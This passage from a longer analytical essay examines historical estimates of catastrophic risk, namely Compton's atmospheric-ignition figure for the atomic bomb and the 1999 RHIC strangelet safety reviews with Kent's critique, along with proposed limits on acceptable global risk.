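The memoir passage contains no number. Compton then wrote that nobody must ever make atomic bombs unless Oppenheimer's team firmly concluded that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. This rule is stricter than the one in *The American Weekly*. It does not allow a risk of three in a million, and it requires the bomb's builders to show that ignition is impossible, whereas Buck's rule requires somebody to show that the risk is too high.

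Buck could not have copied the number from that passage, and a novelist with no scientific training seems unlikely to have invented it. The most likely source is Compton himself, perhaps trying to tell a layperson that the chance was tiny. He is much less likely to have set a limit in 1942 and later checked a calculation against it, because Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations. Compton's memory of the episode was also unreliable in other ways. Ball notes that Compton seemed to describe nuclear fusion as something Oppenheimer's team had just discovered, although physicists had understood for decades that it was possible.

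Kent's main point holds despite most of this. He took the statement as evidence that Compton thought a real risk of three in a million was about the most anyone could accept for the sake of the Allied bomb. If Compton said it at all, even if he improvised it in 1959, he evidently thought the number would sound responsible.

### Copying errors

Horgan wrote in 2015 that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million, and repeated this in 2023. Three in a million is about one in 333,000, so this mistake makes the risk nine times smaller. News reports have repeated the mistake.

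Horgan's sentence also differs from Buck's account in ways that matter more than the arithmetic. Buck wrote that Compton would not proceed with "the project", meaning building the bomb, but Horgan changed this to approval of the Trinity test. Buck also did not say that Compton did the calculations, which Bethe, Konopinski and Teller did. The idea that Compton did them has since spread to discussions of AI. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a news report in which the physicist Max Tegmark likens his own calculations about advanced AI to Compton's. The 2025 paper by Tegmark and three of his students gives the bomb figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times higher than Buck's.

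### Fermi's ten percent

A much higher estimate is attributed to Enrico Fermi. Jason Matheny, then director of the Georgetown research center CSET, wrote in a comment to Axios that "by one account" Fermi put the probability of igniting the atmosphere as high as 10 percent. In the comment, which CSET reposted, he added that physicists did the calculations showing this to be impossible only after Trinity. Bethe's 1942 estimate, whatever its quality, contradicts that claim about timing.

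The account is probably the one in *The Doomsday Machine* by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner. According to *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a blog post about the book, Fermi supposedly said before the test that it would take a miracle for the atmosphere to ignite, then added, "I reckon the chance of a miracle to be about ten percent."

This is a strange way to state an estimate, since people don't usually call a one-in-ten event a miracle. It sounds like a joke, much like the bets Fermi offered at the test. In an oral history excerpted on Slashdot, General Groves recalled being annoyed by these bets, which included whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. According to Bethe, Fermi did not believe that ignition was possible and only wanted to relieve the tension.

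Ellsberg disagreed, writing that Fermi never accepted Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. He also interviewed David Hawkins, the Manhattan Project's official historian, who told him firmly that no theoretical calculation before Trinity had confirmed that the chance was zero. Hawkins thought that even if one had, the experimental physicists would have known it could contain an error or leave something out. He had sounded more certain in the official history, where he wrote that science and common sense ruled ignition out. Wellerstein does not accept Ellsberg's whole argument, but he credits Ellsberg with showing that people in 1945 could not dismiss the idea as easily as Bethe later did.

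Fermi may therefore have had doubts that Bethe did not share. But the ten percent figure comes from a secondhand quip, which is too little evidence to cite it as Fermi's estimate.

### Seven thousand expected deaths

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. At the limit that Buck reported, the expected toll was

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.3 × 10⁹ = 6,900 deaths.

The errors in copying change this a good deal.

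| Version of the figure | Probability | Expected deaths among 2.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Three in a million, from Buck | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6,900 |
| One in three million | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | about 770 |
| Three in 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 69,000 |
| Ten percent, attributed to Fermi | 10⁻¹ | 230 million |

On Kent's reasoning, such a gamble is at least as bad as 6,900 certain deaths. For a particle collider, he guessed that most people would tolerate at most about ten deaths. A weapon in a world war is different because it could save lives by ending the war sooner. The Second World War killed roughly 60 to 80 million people in six years, or about 30,000 a day, so a bomb that ended it even one day sooner might save more than 7,000 lives. The governments that built the bomb also accepted killing on a larger scale, since the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 150,000 people.

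The fear of a German bomb strengthens the case, at least for 1942. Otto Frisch, whose memorandum with Rudolf Peierls started the British bomb project, later explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. Ord considers the threat serious even with hindsight. German physicists understood by July 1940 that plutonium might fuel a bomb, and by April 1942 they had an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months ahead of the Americans. Ord thinks racing the Germans was a reasonable way to keep Hitler from being the only leader with atomic weapons, though it probably also made a German bomb somewhat more likely.

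An expected toll of 7,000 deaths equals a one percent chance of 700,000 deaths. Hitler could easily have killed more people than that with a monopoly on atomic bombs, and in 1942 few of the physicists would have put the chance of his getting that monopoly as low as one percent. Refusing to build the bomb would not have removed the danger of ignition either, because, as Ord points out, a secret German test could have set off the same disaster if Teller's fear had been correct. A limit of three in a million therefore looks defensible for a country at war with Nazi Germany, if only the number of lives is considered.

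Compton rejected that trade in his memoir. He wrote that Nazi rule would be better than a chance of ending mankind, presumably because people can outlive a tyranny but not the burning of the atmosphere. If extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, as he believed, then 7,000 is too low a measure of what was at stake.

The German argument also no longer applied by the time of the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered about ten weeks earlier, in May 1945. Einstein, who had signed the letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. The war with Japan continued, and people still argue over whether blockade and conventional bombing would have ended it without the bomb. If Compton's limit depended on the fear of Hitler, someone should have reconsidered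 it after Germany surrendered.

Most of the 2.3 billion people at risk were not American, and many lived in countries that had stayed out of the war. Ord doubts that a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for all of them that the checking had been thorough enough. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe because their country stood to gain so much from it. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead without telling anyone outside. Its members could have looked for flaws in the physics and argued that even a small remaining risk was too great.

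## The 1999 safety reviews of the RHIC collider

Physicists had asked in secret whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. The next alarm of this kind began publicly, with a letter from Walter Wagner that *Scientific American* printed in July 1999 under the heading "Black Holes at Brookhaven?" Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its RHIC collider, which would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In a reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek raised a different danger, that the collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks. He compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact, but thought a disaster implausible. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) suggested in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that his comparison may have set off the public alarm. On July 18 the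 London *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and *New Scientist* followed in August with "Black Hole Ate My Planet".

John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists to collect the safety arguments about each "disaster scenario" in a single report. They were Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. Busza led one of the experiments that would use the collider. The four released *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (the Brookhaven review) in October 1999 and revised it in 2000. They concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded every catastrophe anyone had proposed, and they saw no reason to delay the collider. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, three theorists at CERN, had finished their own analysis in September 1999.

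### Black holes and vacuum decay

Wagner's letter was about the fear that a collision would squeeze enough energy into one place to form a black hole, which would then swallow the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues thought that some of this anxiety came from confusing total energy with energy density. Two gold nuclei colliding at RHIC would have a total energy of about 40 trillion electron volts, more than in any earlier accelerator collision, but this is only six millionths of a joule. In their example, hitting a fastball involves millions of times more energy, but that energy is spread over a whole baseball.

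They then estimated how strongly gravity would act at the densities inside a RHIC collision. On a scale where 1 means gravity is as strong as the nuclear force, they got 10⁻²² for ordinary gravity and 10⁻³⁴ for its quantum effects. They added that lower-energy accelerators had already compressed nuclear matter more effectively, because slower nuclei are better at stopping each other. Nobody had seen any sign of matter clumping under its own gravity in those experiments.

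Vacuum decay would destroy much more than the Earth. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that could exist in several states, much as water can be liquid or solid. If space is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Theory strongly suggested that triggering vacuum decay would take far higher energy densities than RHIC's, but Jaffe and colleagues conceded that theory alone could hardly give a compelling bound, so they turned to cosmic rays.

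Cosmic rays are nuclei and other particles that fly through space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can give them. They have been colliding with each other and with other matter for billions of years. The cosmic-ray argument uses this record to estimate a limit on the risk from a collider. If *N* collisions like the planned ones have occurred in nature without a disaster, the chance of a disaster in any one such collision is probably below about 1/*N*, so an experiment with *n* collisions carries a risk below about *n*/*N*.

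The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had done the count for vacuum decay in 1983. They considered every collision in our past light cone, which is the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. Because vacuum decay travels at the speed of light, a decay anywhere in that region would already have destroyed the Earth. Hut and Rees found about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's. Physicists expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so the bound on the risk for the whole run is

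2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The count was uncertain because nobody had directly measured how many nuclei heavier than iron and nickel arrive at such energies, so Jaffe and colleagues extrapolated from lower energies. Even if the count were a billion times too high, the bound would still be 2 × 10⁻²⁷. Critics later raised the harder objection that nobody could be alive to observe a region where the vacuum had decayed.

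### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

Both groups gave most of their attention to strangelets, which are small lumps of matter made of up, down and strange quarks. Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. No two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so some quarks in a dense lump have to take high-energy states. Adding strange quarks makes more low-energy states available. Strange quarks are heavier, which raises the energy, but Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that the total might still be lower. Strange matter would then be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei would still not turn into it by themselves, because changing one or a few quarks raises the energy, and many would have to change at the same moment.

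A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei, gather electrons and sit in the collider wall like an unusual atom, but a negatively charged one would attract a nucleus and absorb it. This might make the strangelet positive, but it would then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb the next nucleus. Dar and colleagues calculated that at about 0.3 billionths of a gram it would become too heavy for the surrounding material to hold and would sink to the center of the Earth. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball with a radius of about 100 meters. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the feared destruction would come only after many years.

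Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions that would all have to hold:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk, even without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star.
- Strangelets last long enough to do harm even when they are very small, since a collision could make only small ones.
- A collision between heavy nuclei can produce such a strangelet.
- The most stable strangelets have a negative charge.

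Calculations suggested that strange matter was probably not stable in bulk, but they could not settle the question. Nobody had found any strange matter. A light strangelet would behave chemically like a common element with a much heavier nucleus, such as nitrogen at seven times its normal weight, and searches for such atoms had failed. Small strangelets seemed even less stable than bulk strange matter, because a surface adds energy, as it does in a water droplet, and a small lump has more surface relative to its volume.

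A strangelet's charge was also likely to be positive. Strange quarks are heavier than up or down quarks, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them than of either other kind, which leaves it with a positive charge. Strong enough forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also tend to break strange matter apart. This makes a strangelet less likely to be both negatively charged and stable, as a dangerous one would have to be.

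Jaffe and colleagues were most confident that RHIC could not produce a dangerous strangelet. Typical energies in the fireball of a gold collision are about ten times those that would hold a strangelet together, so a strangelet would have to condense out of matter much too hot for it. They also cited two models of how often strangelets might form. In the first, based on data from lower energies, each added proton or neutron makes a lump 50 times rarer, and each added strange quark makes it about five times rarer still. For a strangelet with an atomic mass of 20 and a charge of +2, this gives about one in 10⁴³ collisions. The second model treats the fireball as a gas in equilibrium and gives one in 2 × 10²⁷.

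Both figures are for the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older and less powerful Brookhaven accelerator, and the reviewers expected strangelets to be even rarer at RHIC. At the higher of the two rates, RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would have about one chance in 10¹⁶ of producing one such strangelet, which would be harmless. A negative strangelet of the same mass would be rarer still because it needs 22 strange quarks instead of 16. Jaffe and colleagues did not use these figures to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Such an estimate would have been only as reliable as the two models, and the reviewers acknowledged that it was hard to model an event when they knew of no plausible mechanism for it.

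Direct searches could not replace the models. Searches at the AGS and CERN had found no strangelets of either charge, but at best this showed that fewer than one collision in a billion produces one. RHIC was going to have 200 billion collisions.

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) argued that even positively charged strangelets called for some caution. The Sun's gravity would push a strangelet together with other nuclei whatever its charge. A strangelet is very unlikely to reach the Sun by itself, but engineers send spacecraft toward it, and Kent thought reused parts of particle detectors were more likely than most objects to be on board.

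### The survival of the Moon

The reviewers also wanted evidence that depended less on theory, and the Moon seemed to provide it. It has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its iron-rich surface directly. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei at least as energetic as those in an AGS beam strike iron nuclei on the Moon about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second, or about 10²⁸ times over five billion years. If any of these collisions had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now consist of strange matter.

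Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by 10²⁸ gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, but this ignores how fast a strangelet would be moving. At RHIC two nuclei meet head-on at equal speeds, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest, whereas on the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one and most of the debris flies on at close to the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably hit other nuclei and break up before it could stop.

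Jaffe and colleagues assumed that some strangelets would form nearly at rest beside the nucleus that was hit. Between one in a thousand and one in ten million of those produced on the Moon would survive, depending on the details. Jaffe and colleagues used the most cautious figure, one in ten million. This reduces the 10²⁸ lunar collisions to an effective 10²¹ and weakens the bound to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Even this bound depends on iron at AGS energies being a fair substitute for gold at RHIC energies. Cosmic rays that match RHIC's energy are about 400,000 times rarer, and counting only those raises the bound to about 10⁻⁴. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron, and counting only gold striking iron at AGS energies gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the collisions must both involve gold and match RHIC's energy, the calculated figure is larger than 1, so the Moon provides no bound.

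The 2000 revision improved all three bounds by a factor of ten. Jaffe and colleagues realized that if strangelets form as they had assumed, most of those made at RHIC would also break up. Only about one in 50 to one in 125 would survive, which makes the comparison with the Moon less unfavorable.

The reviewers took the strongest of these bounds "very seriously" because theory suggested that lower energies were better for making strangelets and that iron was heavy enough. Both beliefs are reasonable but theoretical, so the bound is less independent of theory than it seems. Kent pointed out that if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei can produce strangelets, the Moon gives no useful bound, however fast the strangelets move. He complained that the reviewers noted this gap in their analysis but left it out of their summary. Dar and colleagues reported that a similar argument, using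 collisions of lead with lead on the Moon, showed only that the risk from five years of running RHIC was below about one in a thousand.

### The supernova rate

Dar and colleagues wanted a bound that would hold even if collisions produced strangelets only at rest relative to the center of the collision. In that case, every strangelet made on the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and be destroyed, while those made at RHIC would survive. They considered this assumption completely contrary to what physicists expected, but adopted it as the worst case. They also assumed that only nuclei about as heavy as gold or lead, colliding at RHIC's energy or above, could make strangelets.

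They then looked for natural collisions like those in the collider. In interstellar space, two cosmic rays occasionally meet almost head-on with nearly equal energies. A strangelet from such a collision would move slowly enough to survive and would drift in the gas until the gas collapsed into a star. It would then consume the star, releasing more energy than a supernova's visible explosion. Astronomers count supernovae, so they would notice if this happened often.

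Let *p* be the probability that a single heavy collision makes a slow strangelet. From the measured flow of cosmic rays, Dar and colleagues calculated that each cubic centimeter of a galaxy's disk would have accumulated about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* strangelets in ten billion years. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimeters of gas, so on average it would contain

10⁵⁷ × 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* = 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets.

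A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars. If strangelets destroyed the contaminated ones over ten billion years, the galaxy would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year. Observed supernovae occur fewer than five times per thousand years in such a galaxy, and Dar and colleagues judged that astronomers could not have overlooked an extra 50 percent. Strangelets could therefore destroy at most 2.5 stars per thousand years, which means that *p* is below 10⁻¹⁹. For RHIC's ten-year run, the bound is

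10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10⁻⁸.

They also considered strangelets that consume a star too slowly to make it explode. Such stars would shine unusually brightly, and the galaxy's total brightness gives the same bound. If stars take a hundred times longer to convert than planets, the bound weakens to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Jaffe and colleagues thought this was overcautious. They counted iron as well as gold, and AGS energies as well as RHIC's, and put the bound nearer 10⁻²¹. But other assumptions in the calculation were less cautious. Dar and colleagues assumed that a strangelet survives hitting a nucleus if it is moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light. The bound depends on the cube of this speed limit, so if the true limit were half as high, the bound would be eight times weaker, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Kent thought this assumption was the weakest point in the argument.

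The calculation also requires strangelets to last for the millions of years before a star forms. A strangelet that lasted only a millionth of a second would decay harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have time to reach solid matter and start growing. Wagner and Kent both corresponded with the reviewers about this possibility, and the reviewers accepted in their revised version that it would make the supernova bound useless. Jaffe and colleagues replied that even a ten-millionth of a second was near the upper limit of the lifetimes they had estimated. Kent also suggested other ways the bound could fail, such as strangelets turning into something harmless when they absorbed hydrogen, the main ingredient of interstellar gas.

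A short lifetime does not affect the Moon argument, because a strangelet made there would have as much time to react as one made at RHIC. Both bounds would fail only if strangelets were short-lived in space and the Moon argument also failed, perhaps because strangelets form only at rest or only when two very heavy nuclei collide. Jaffe and colleagues called the "only at rest" assumption "bizarre" and the short lifetime "highly contrived". Kent, writing as a devil's advocate, wanted to know how sure anyone could be that such assumptions were false, though he did not claim that either was likely. Ord thinks the Manhattan Project should have had a red team to play a similar role.

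The main bounds that the two groups' calculations imply for a ten-year run are these:

| Evidence | Collisions counted | 1999 bound | 2000 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernova rate (Dar and colleagues) | Gold or lead at RHIC energy | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | – |
| Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Iron on iron at AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Moon | Iron on iron at RHIC energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Moon | Gold on iron at AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
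| Moon | Gold on iron at RHIC energy | none | none |

### "A comfortable margin of error"

In the first version of the review, Jaffe and colleagues stated the Moon bounds as numbers of strangelets rather than as probabilities. They supposed that RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, and calculated how many would then have come to rest on the Moon during the Moon's lifetime. The answer was about 10,000 counting iron-on-iron collisions at RHIC energy, and about 50,000 counting gold-on-iron collisions at AGS energy. They wrote that because the Moon still exists, these cases left "a comfortable margin of error".

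Kent converted the numbers into bounds and found that a comfortable margin meant the risk of destroying the Earth could be as high as about one in 10,000. With six billion people alive, that is up to 600,000 expected deaths. He wrote that "no sane person" would try to reassure the public with such a figure.

The Moon's survival rules out the possibility that RHIC was almost certain to destroy the Earth, but a safety case also has to rule out small risks. If the probability of a catastrophe at RHIC is *r*, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is about 10,000 × *r*. The probability that there were none, and that the Moon therefore survived, is e^(−10,000*r*).

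| Risk at RHIC | Expected strangelets on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005 percent |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3 | 5 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90 percent |

If the risk at RHIC had been one in 10,000, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. By the statistical rule of three, the bound at 95 percent confidence is three times higher, or three in 10,000.

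Kent guessed in 2015 that the mistake came from misjudging how a lower risk at RHIC would change the Moon's chance of survival. If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, that chance would be about e^(−10,000), a number so small that multiplying it by almost anything makes no difference. A lower risk, however, reduces the exponent. At a risk of one in 10,000, the exponent falls from 10,000 to 1, and the Moon's chance of survival is about 37%.

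The reviewers made a similar mistake about the supernova argument, writing that its limit on *p* was "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". At that required value, RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years. Kent noted that a collider that just met this requirement would probably destroy the Earth.

Kent's 2015 note also contains an arithmetic slip. He argued that, depending on how one reasons about the Moon's survival, the published bounds might shrink by a factor of e⁻¹ at most, and that on the reviewers' most cautious assumptions nobody could derive a bound better than "1 in 36788". But e⁻¹ × 10⁻⁵ is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 272,000. The first version's 10⁻⁴ would give about one in 27,000. Kent seems to have multiplied 100,000 by e⁻¹ when he should have divided by it. The error does not damage his case, since he considered the extra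 factor unimportant.

### The reviewers fall back on theory

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the phrase about a comfortable margin. They wrote in the second version that they "do not attempt to decide" what risk would be acceptable, or to weigh the probability of a catastrophe against its severity. They also admitted that, on worst-case assumptions, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger from strangelets.

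They maintained that RHIC was safe because theory alone ruled out a dangerous strangelet. They argued that the assumptions under which the cosmic-ray bounds fail do not make strangelets more likely, and that a catastrophe would still require several independent and robust theoretical arguments to all be wrong.

They were right that losing a bound does not raise the risk. The claim that the arguments are independent is harder to assess. Most of the arguments about strangelets depend on the theory of the forces between quarks, and the reviewers conceded that physicists could not perfectly predict complex phenomena from it. An error in how physicists apply that theory could undermine more than one argument. But there is a trade-off between negative charge and stability, so a dangerous strangelet, which would need both, is less likely than if the two were unrelated. The theoretical case looks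 strong, although nobody quantified its strength.

Some physicists wanted more than theory. In a 1999 commentary in *Nature*, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough to assuage our fears". They were reassured by the supernova bound. Kent allowed that relying on theory might be defensible, but objected that the reviewers had originally made a different case to the public. His objection is only partly fair, because the reviewers already stated in the first version of their review that theory firmly excluded a dangerous strangelet, though they also wrote that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance".

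Kent's complaint about the decision itself is stronger. As he understood it, the US government authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorization after the revision or drew the public's attention to it. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. Nobody had agreed beforehand on a limit for acceptable risk, and none of the bounds in the table of RHIC results comes close to meeting the one Kent later proposed.

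### How long RHIC ran

RHIC began colliding beams in the summer of 2000. Its experiments showed that the matter created in gold collisions behaves like a liquid with almost no internal friction, when physicists had expected something closer to a gas (Dunlop and Fischer, *The many lives of RHIC*, 2026). The collider ran for much longer than the ten years assumed in the safety calculations. Its last beams collided on February 6, 2026, at the end of its 25th run (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *A Smashing Success*, 2026).

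RHIC also produced many more collisions than the reviewers had assumed. The public radio station WSHU (2026) reported a total of more than 300 trillion, about 1,500 times the assumed 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions, although the total includes collisions of protons and lighter nuclei. In the final run alone, one detector recorded 40 billion snapshots of gold collisions, twice the number of collisions that Dar and colleagues had expected in a year.

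The bounds grow in proportion to the number of gold collisions, so those calculated for a ten-year run are too low for the number RHIC actually produced. If all 300 trillion collisions had been between gold nuclei, the supernova bound would have been 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The Earth's survival since 2000 rules out a fast catastrophe, but not the slow one that Dar and colleagues also considered, which could take a billion years. Workers are now dismantling one of RHIC's two rings to make way for the Electron–Ion Collider.

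## How small a risk may be imposed on everyone

Dar and colleagues called their supernova bound for RHIC "safe and stringent" but did not compare it with the safety standards for any other hazard. Kent thought physicists should not decide by themselves how large a risk was acceptable. In a 2004 paper in *Risk Analysis*, he tried to derive a limit from judgments people already make about smaller dangers. He set aside the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets and considered only whether the bounds were reassuring on their own.

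### An experiment certain to kill 120 people

The supernova bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸ for RHIC's planned ten-year run, and about six billion people were alive. The bound therefore allows up to

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

Kent then supposed that the collider was certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, perhaps through a radiation hazard. He thought the government would clearly have refused permission. He also held that a gamble with everyone's lives is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same average number, which implies that the government should also refuse a risk as high as the bound.

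The claim about the 120 deaths is a guess about politics, but it is very likely right. Governments approve roads knowing that people will die on them, but the people at risk also get to use the road. A physics experiment offers much less to most of the people it endangers.

The principle that equates gambles with certain deaths is easier to reject. De Rújula did so when he called multiplying the probability by the number of deaths "absurd". Kent replied that anyone with automatic faith in the risk expertise of scientists whom institutions choose to argue for safety should contemplate that remark. The reply was unkind, but anyone who refuses to multiply needs another way to account for how many people would die, since a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would be trivial if it fell on a single volunteer.

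Kent also multiplied probability by population to judge when a risk is negligible. Since one certain death is not negligible, the expected deaths must be well below one, which means a probability well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Among the strangelet bounds for RHIC, only the most favorable one from the Moon, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, is lower. It allows 0.12 expected deaths, which is about as bad as a one-in-eight chance of killing one person. The least favorable bound from the Moon, 10⁻⁵, allows 60,000 expected deaths.

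### A limit borrowed from nuclear waste

Kent looked at the British rules for burying radioactive waste to see what risks regulators tolerate. The National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk of serious harm from a waste site to be below 10⁻⁵, and wanted operators to keep looking for improvements until it was below 10⁻⁶. These figures applied to the people most exposed because of where or how they lived, usually a group of between a few and a few hundred. An accident of the kind the rules covered would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent used five as a representative figure.

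He read the policy as forbidding a yearly risk above 10⁻⁶ of killing five people. Killing six billion people is at least 1.2 billion times as bad, so the acceptable probability must be smaller by at least that factor:

10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

The supernova bound, at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, is two million times higher.

The answer depends on choices Kent could have made differently. If he had used the board's absolute limit of 10⁻⁵, the result would have been ten times looser. If he had assumed 300 people at risk instead of five, it would have been 60 times looser.

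A more serious difficulty is that the board's rule limits the risk to each exposed person and does not become stricter as more people are exposed. If regulators applied it unchanged to the whole world, they would permit a one-in-a-million chance every year of killing everybody, or 6,000 expected deaths a year. Hardly anyone would accept that, so Kent was right to make the limit depend on the number of people exposed, but the board's figures do not show how the limit should change with that number.

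The American rule for rocket launches avoids this difficulty because it limits total expected casualties to one per 10,000 launches. Dividing this by six billion people gives a limit of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per launch, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per year for a hundred launches. This is more than a thousand times looser than Kent's limit, but the supernova bound is still about a thousand times higher than the launch limit. Kent's conclusion that the bound was inadequate by the standards for other hazards is therefore more secure than his figure of 10⁻¹⁵.

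### Counting future generations

The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ counts only people who are alive now. Kent saw no good reason to value an unknown contemporary above an unknown successor, so he also made a rough estimate of how many people might live in the future. He supposed that humanity lasts as long as the Earth remains habitable, about a billion years, with a steady population of ten billion and lifespans of a hundred years. The number of future lives is then

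10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷.

This is ten million times the present population in round figures, so the limit becomes ten million times stricter, or 10⁻²² per year.

The limit changes in proportion to each assumption. Kent called it optimistic to suppose that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting a billion years. If that chance is only one in a thousand, and humanity otherwise dies out fairly soon, the expected number of future lives falls to about 10¹⁴ and the limit rises to 10⁻¹⁹. Kent left out the possibility of settling other planets, which would increase the expected number of lives and lower the limit.

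Kent found some support for equal treatment in the radiation board's guidelines, which give people living at any future time at least as much protection as people living now. But the board was concerned with waste that might harm people who will exist. It did not say that people ought to come into existence, or that preventing a birth is as bad as a death. Kent acknowledged the problem when he asked who loses if future generations never live. He thought that both they and the living do, and conceded that either answer raises difficulties.

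People can test their own view with a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which the astrophysicist Martin Rees discusses in *Existential Risks*, a 2014 conference paper. How much worse is a disaster that kills everyone than one that kills 90 percent of humanity? Some would say about 10 percent worse, because the death toll is about that much higher. Others would say incomparably worse, because it also prevents all later generations. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Rees sided with the second group, partly because astronomy suggests that humans are an early stage in a much longer development. Kent asked a similar question and accepted that his stricter limit would not persuade anyone who sees little difference. He did not know which view most people hold.

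### Benefits, progress and risky pleasures

Both limits could be criticised for ignoring what people gain by taking the risk. Kent thought this criticism only partly fair. His example of 120 certain deaths already allows for RHIC's benefits, since he claimed that the government would have refused permission despite them. But he conceded that 10⁻¹⁵ might be too strict, because RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that, though small, could be much larger than 10⁻¹⁵. RHIC might also contribute to a discovery that does great harm, so anyone who counts remote benefits has to count remote harms too.

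Rees defends such experiments by pointing to unlikely benefits. He told Carroll that he would invite a congressional committee to ask about the chance that a collider would solve the world's energy problems forever. That chance is tiny, but if it were a thousand times greater than the chance of disaster, it might outweigh the risk. To offset the risk at that ratio, the new energy source would have to be worth a thousandth of the loss, or six million lives if only the living count. This is not absurd for a permanent supply of clean energy. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, it would have to be worth 10¹⁴ lives, which is possible only if it also benefits people for a very long time.

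Rees also cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's phrase "the hidden cost of saying no". But saying no to starting RHIC in 2000 might only have meant delaying it for more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious series of preliminary experiments. Kent thought that such work could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk a great deal.

Others told Kent that limits like his would stop most human activity. He replied that this was too defeatist, and wanted critics to name specific activities his limits would forbid. Carroll has since suggested a candidate, though not in reply to Kent. Opening a jar of pasta sauce carries some chance of releasing a mutated germ that will kill millions. Suppose people have opened a trillion jars without starting a plague. By the rule of three, this shows only that the risk is below about 3 × 10⁻¹² per jar. Since people open many jars every year, experience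 alone could not show that pasta sauce meets a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

People's knowledge of biology reassures them about pasta sauce. Kent's limits are therefore workable only if theory counts as evidence, and Jaffe and colleagues relied on theory when they defended RHIC. But germs in food are better understood than RHIC's collisions, since physicists built RHIC because they did not know exactly what its collisions would produce. Kent did not object to combining theory with bounds, but he warned that the two are not independent, since a mistake in the theory could also undermine the bounds.

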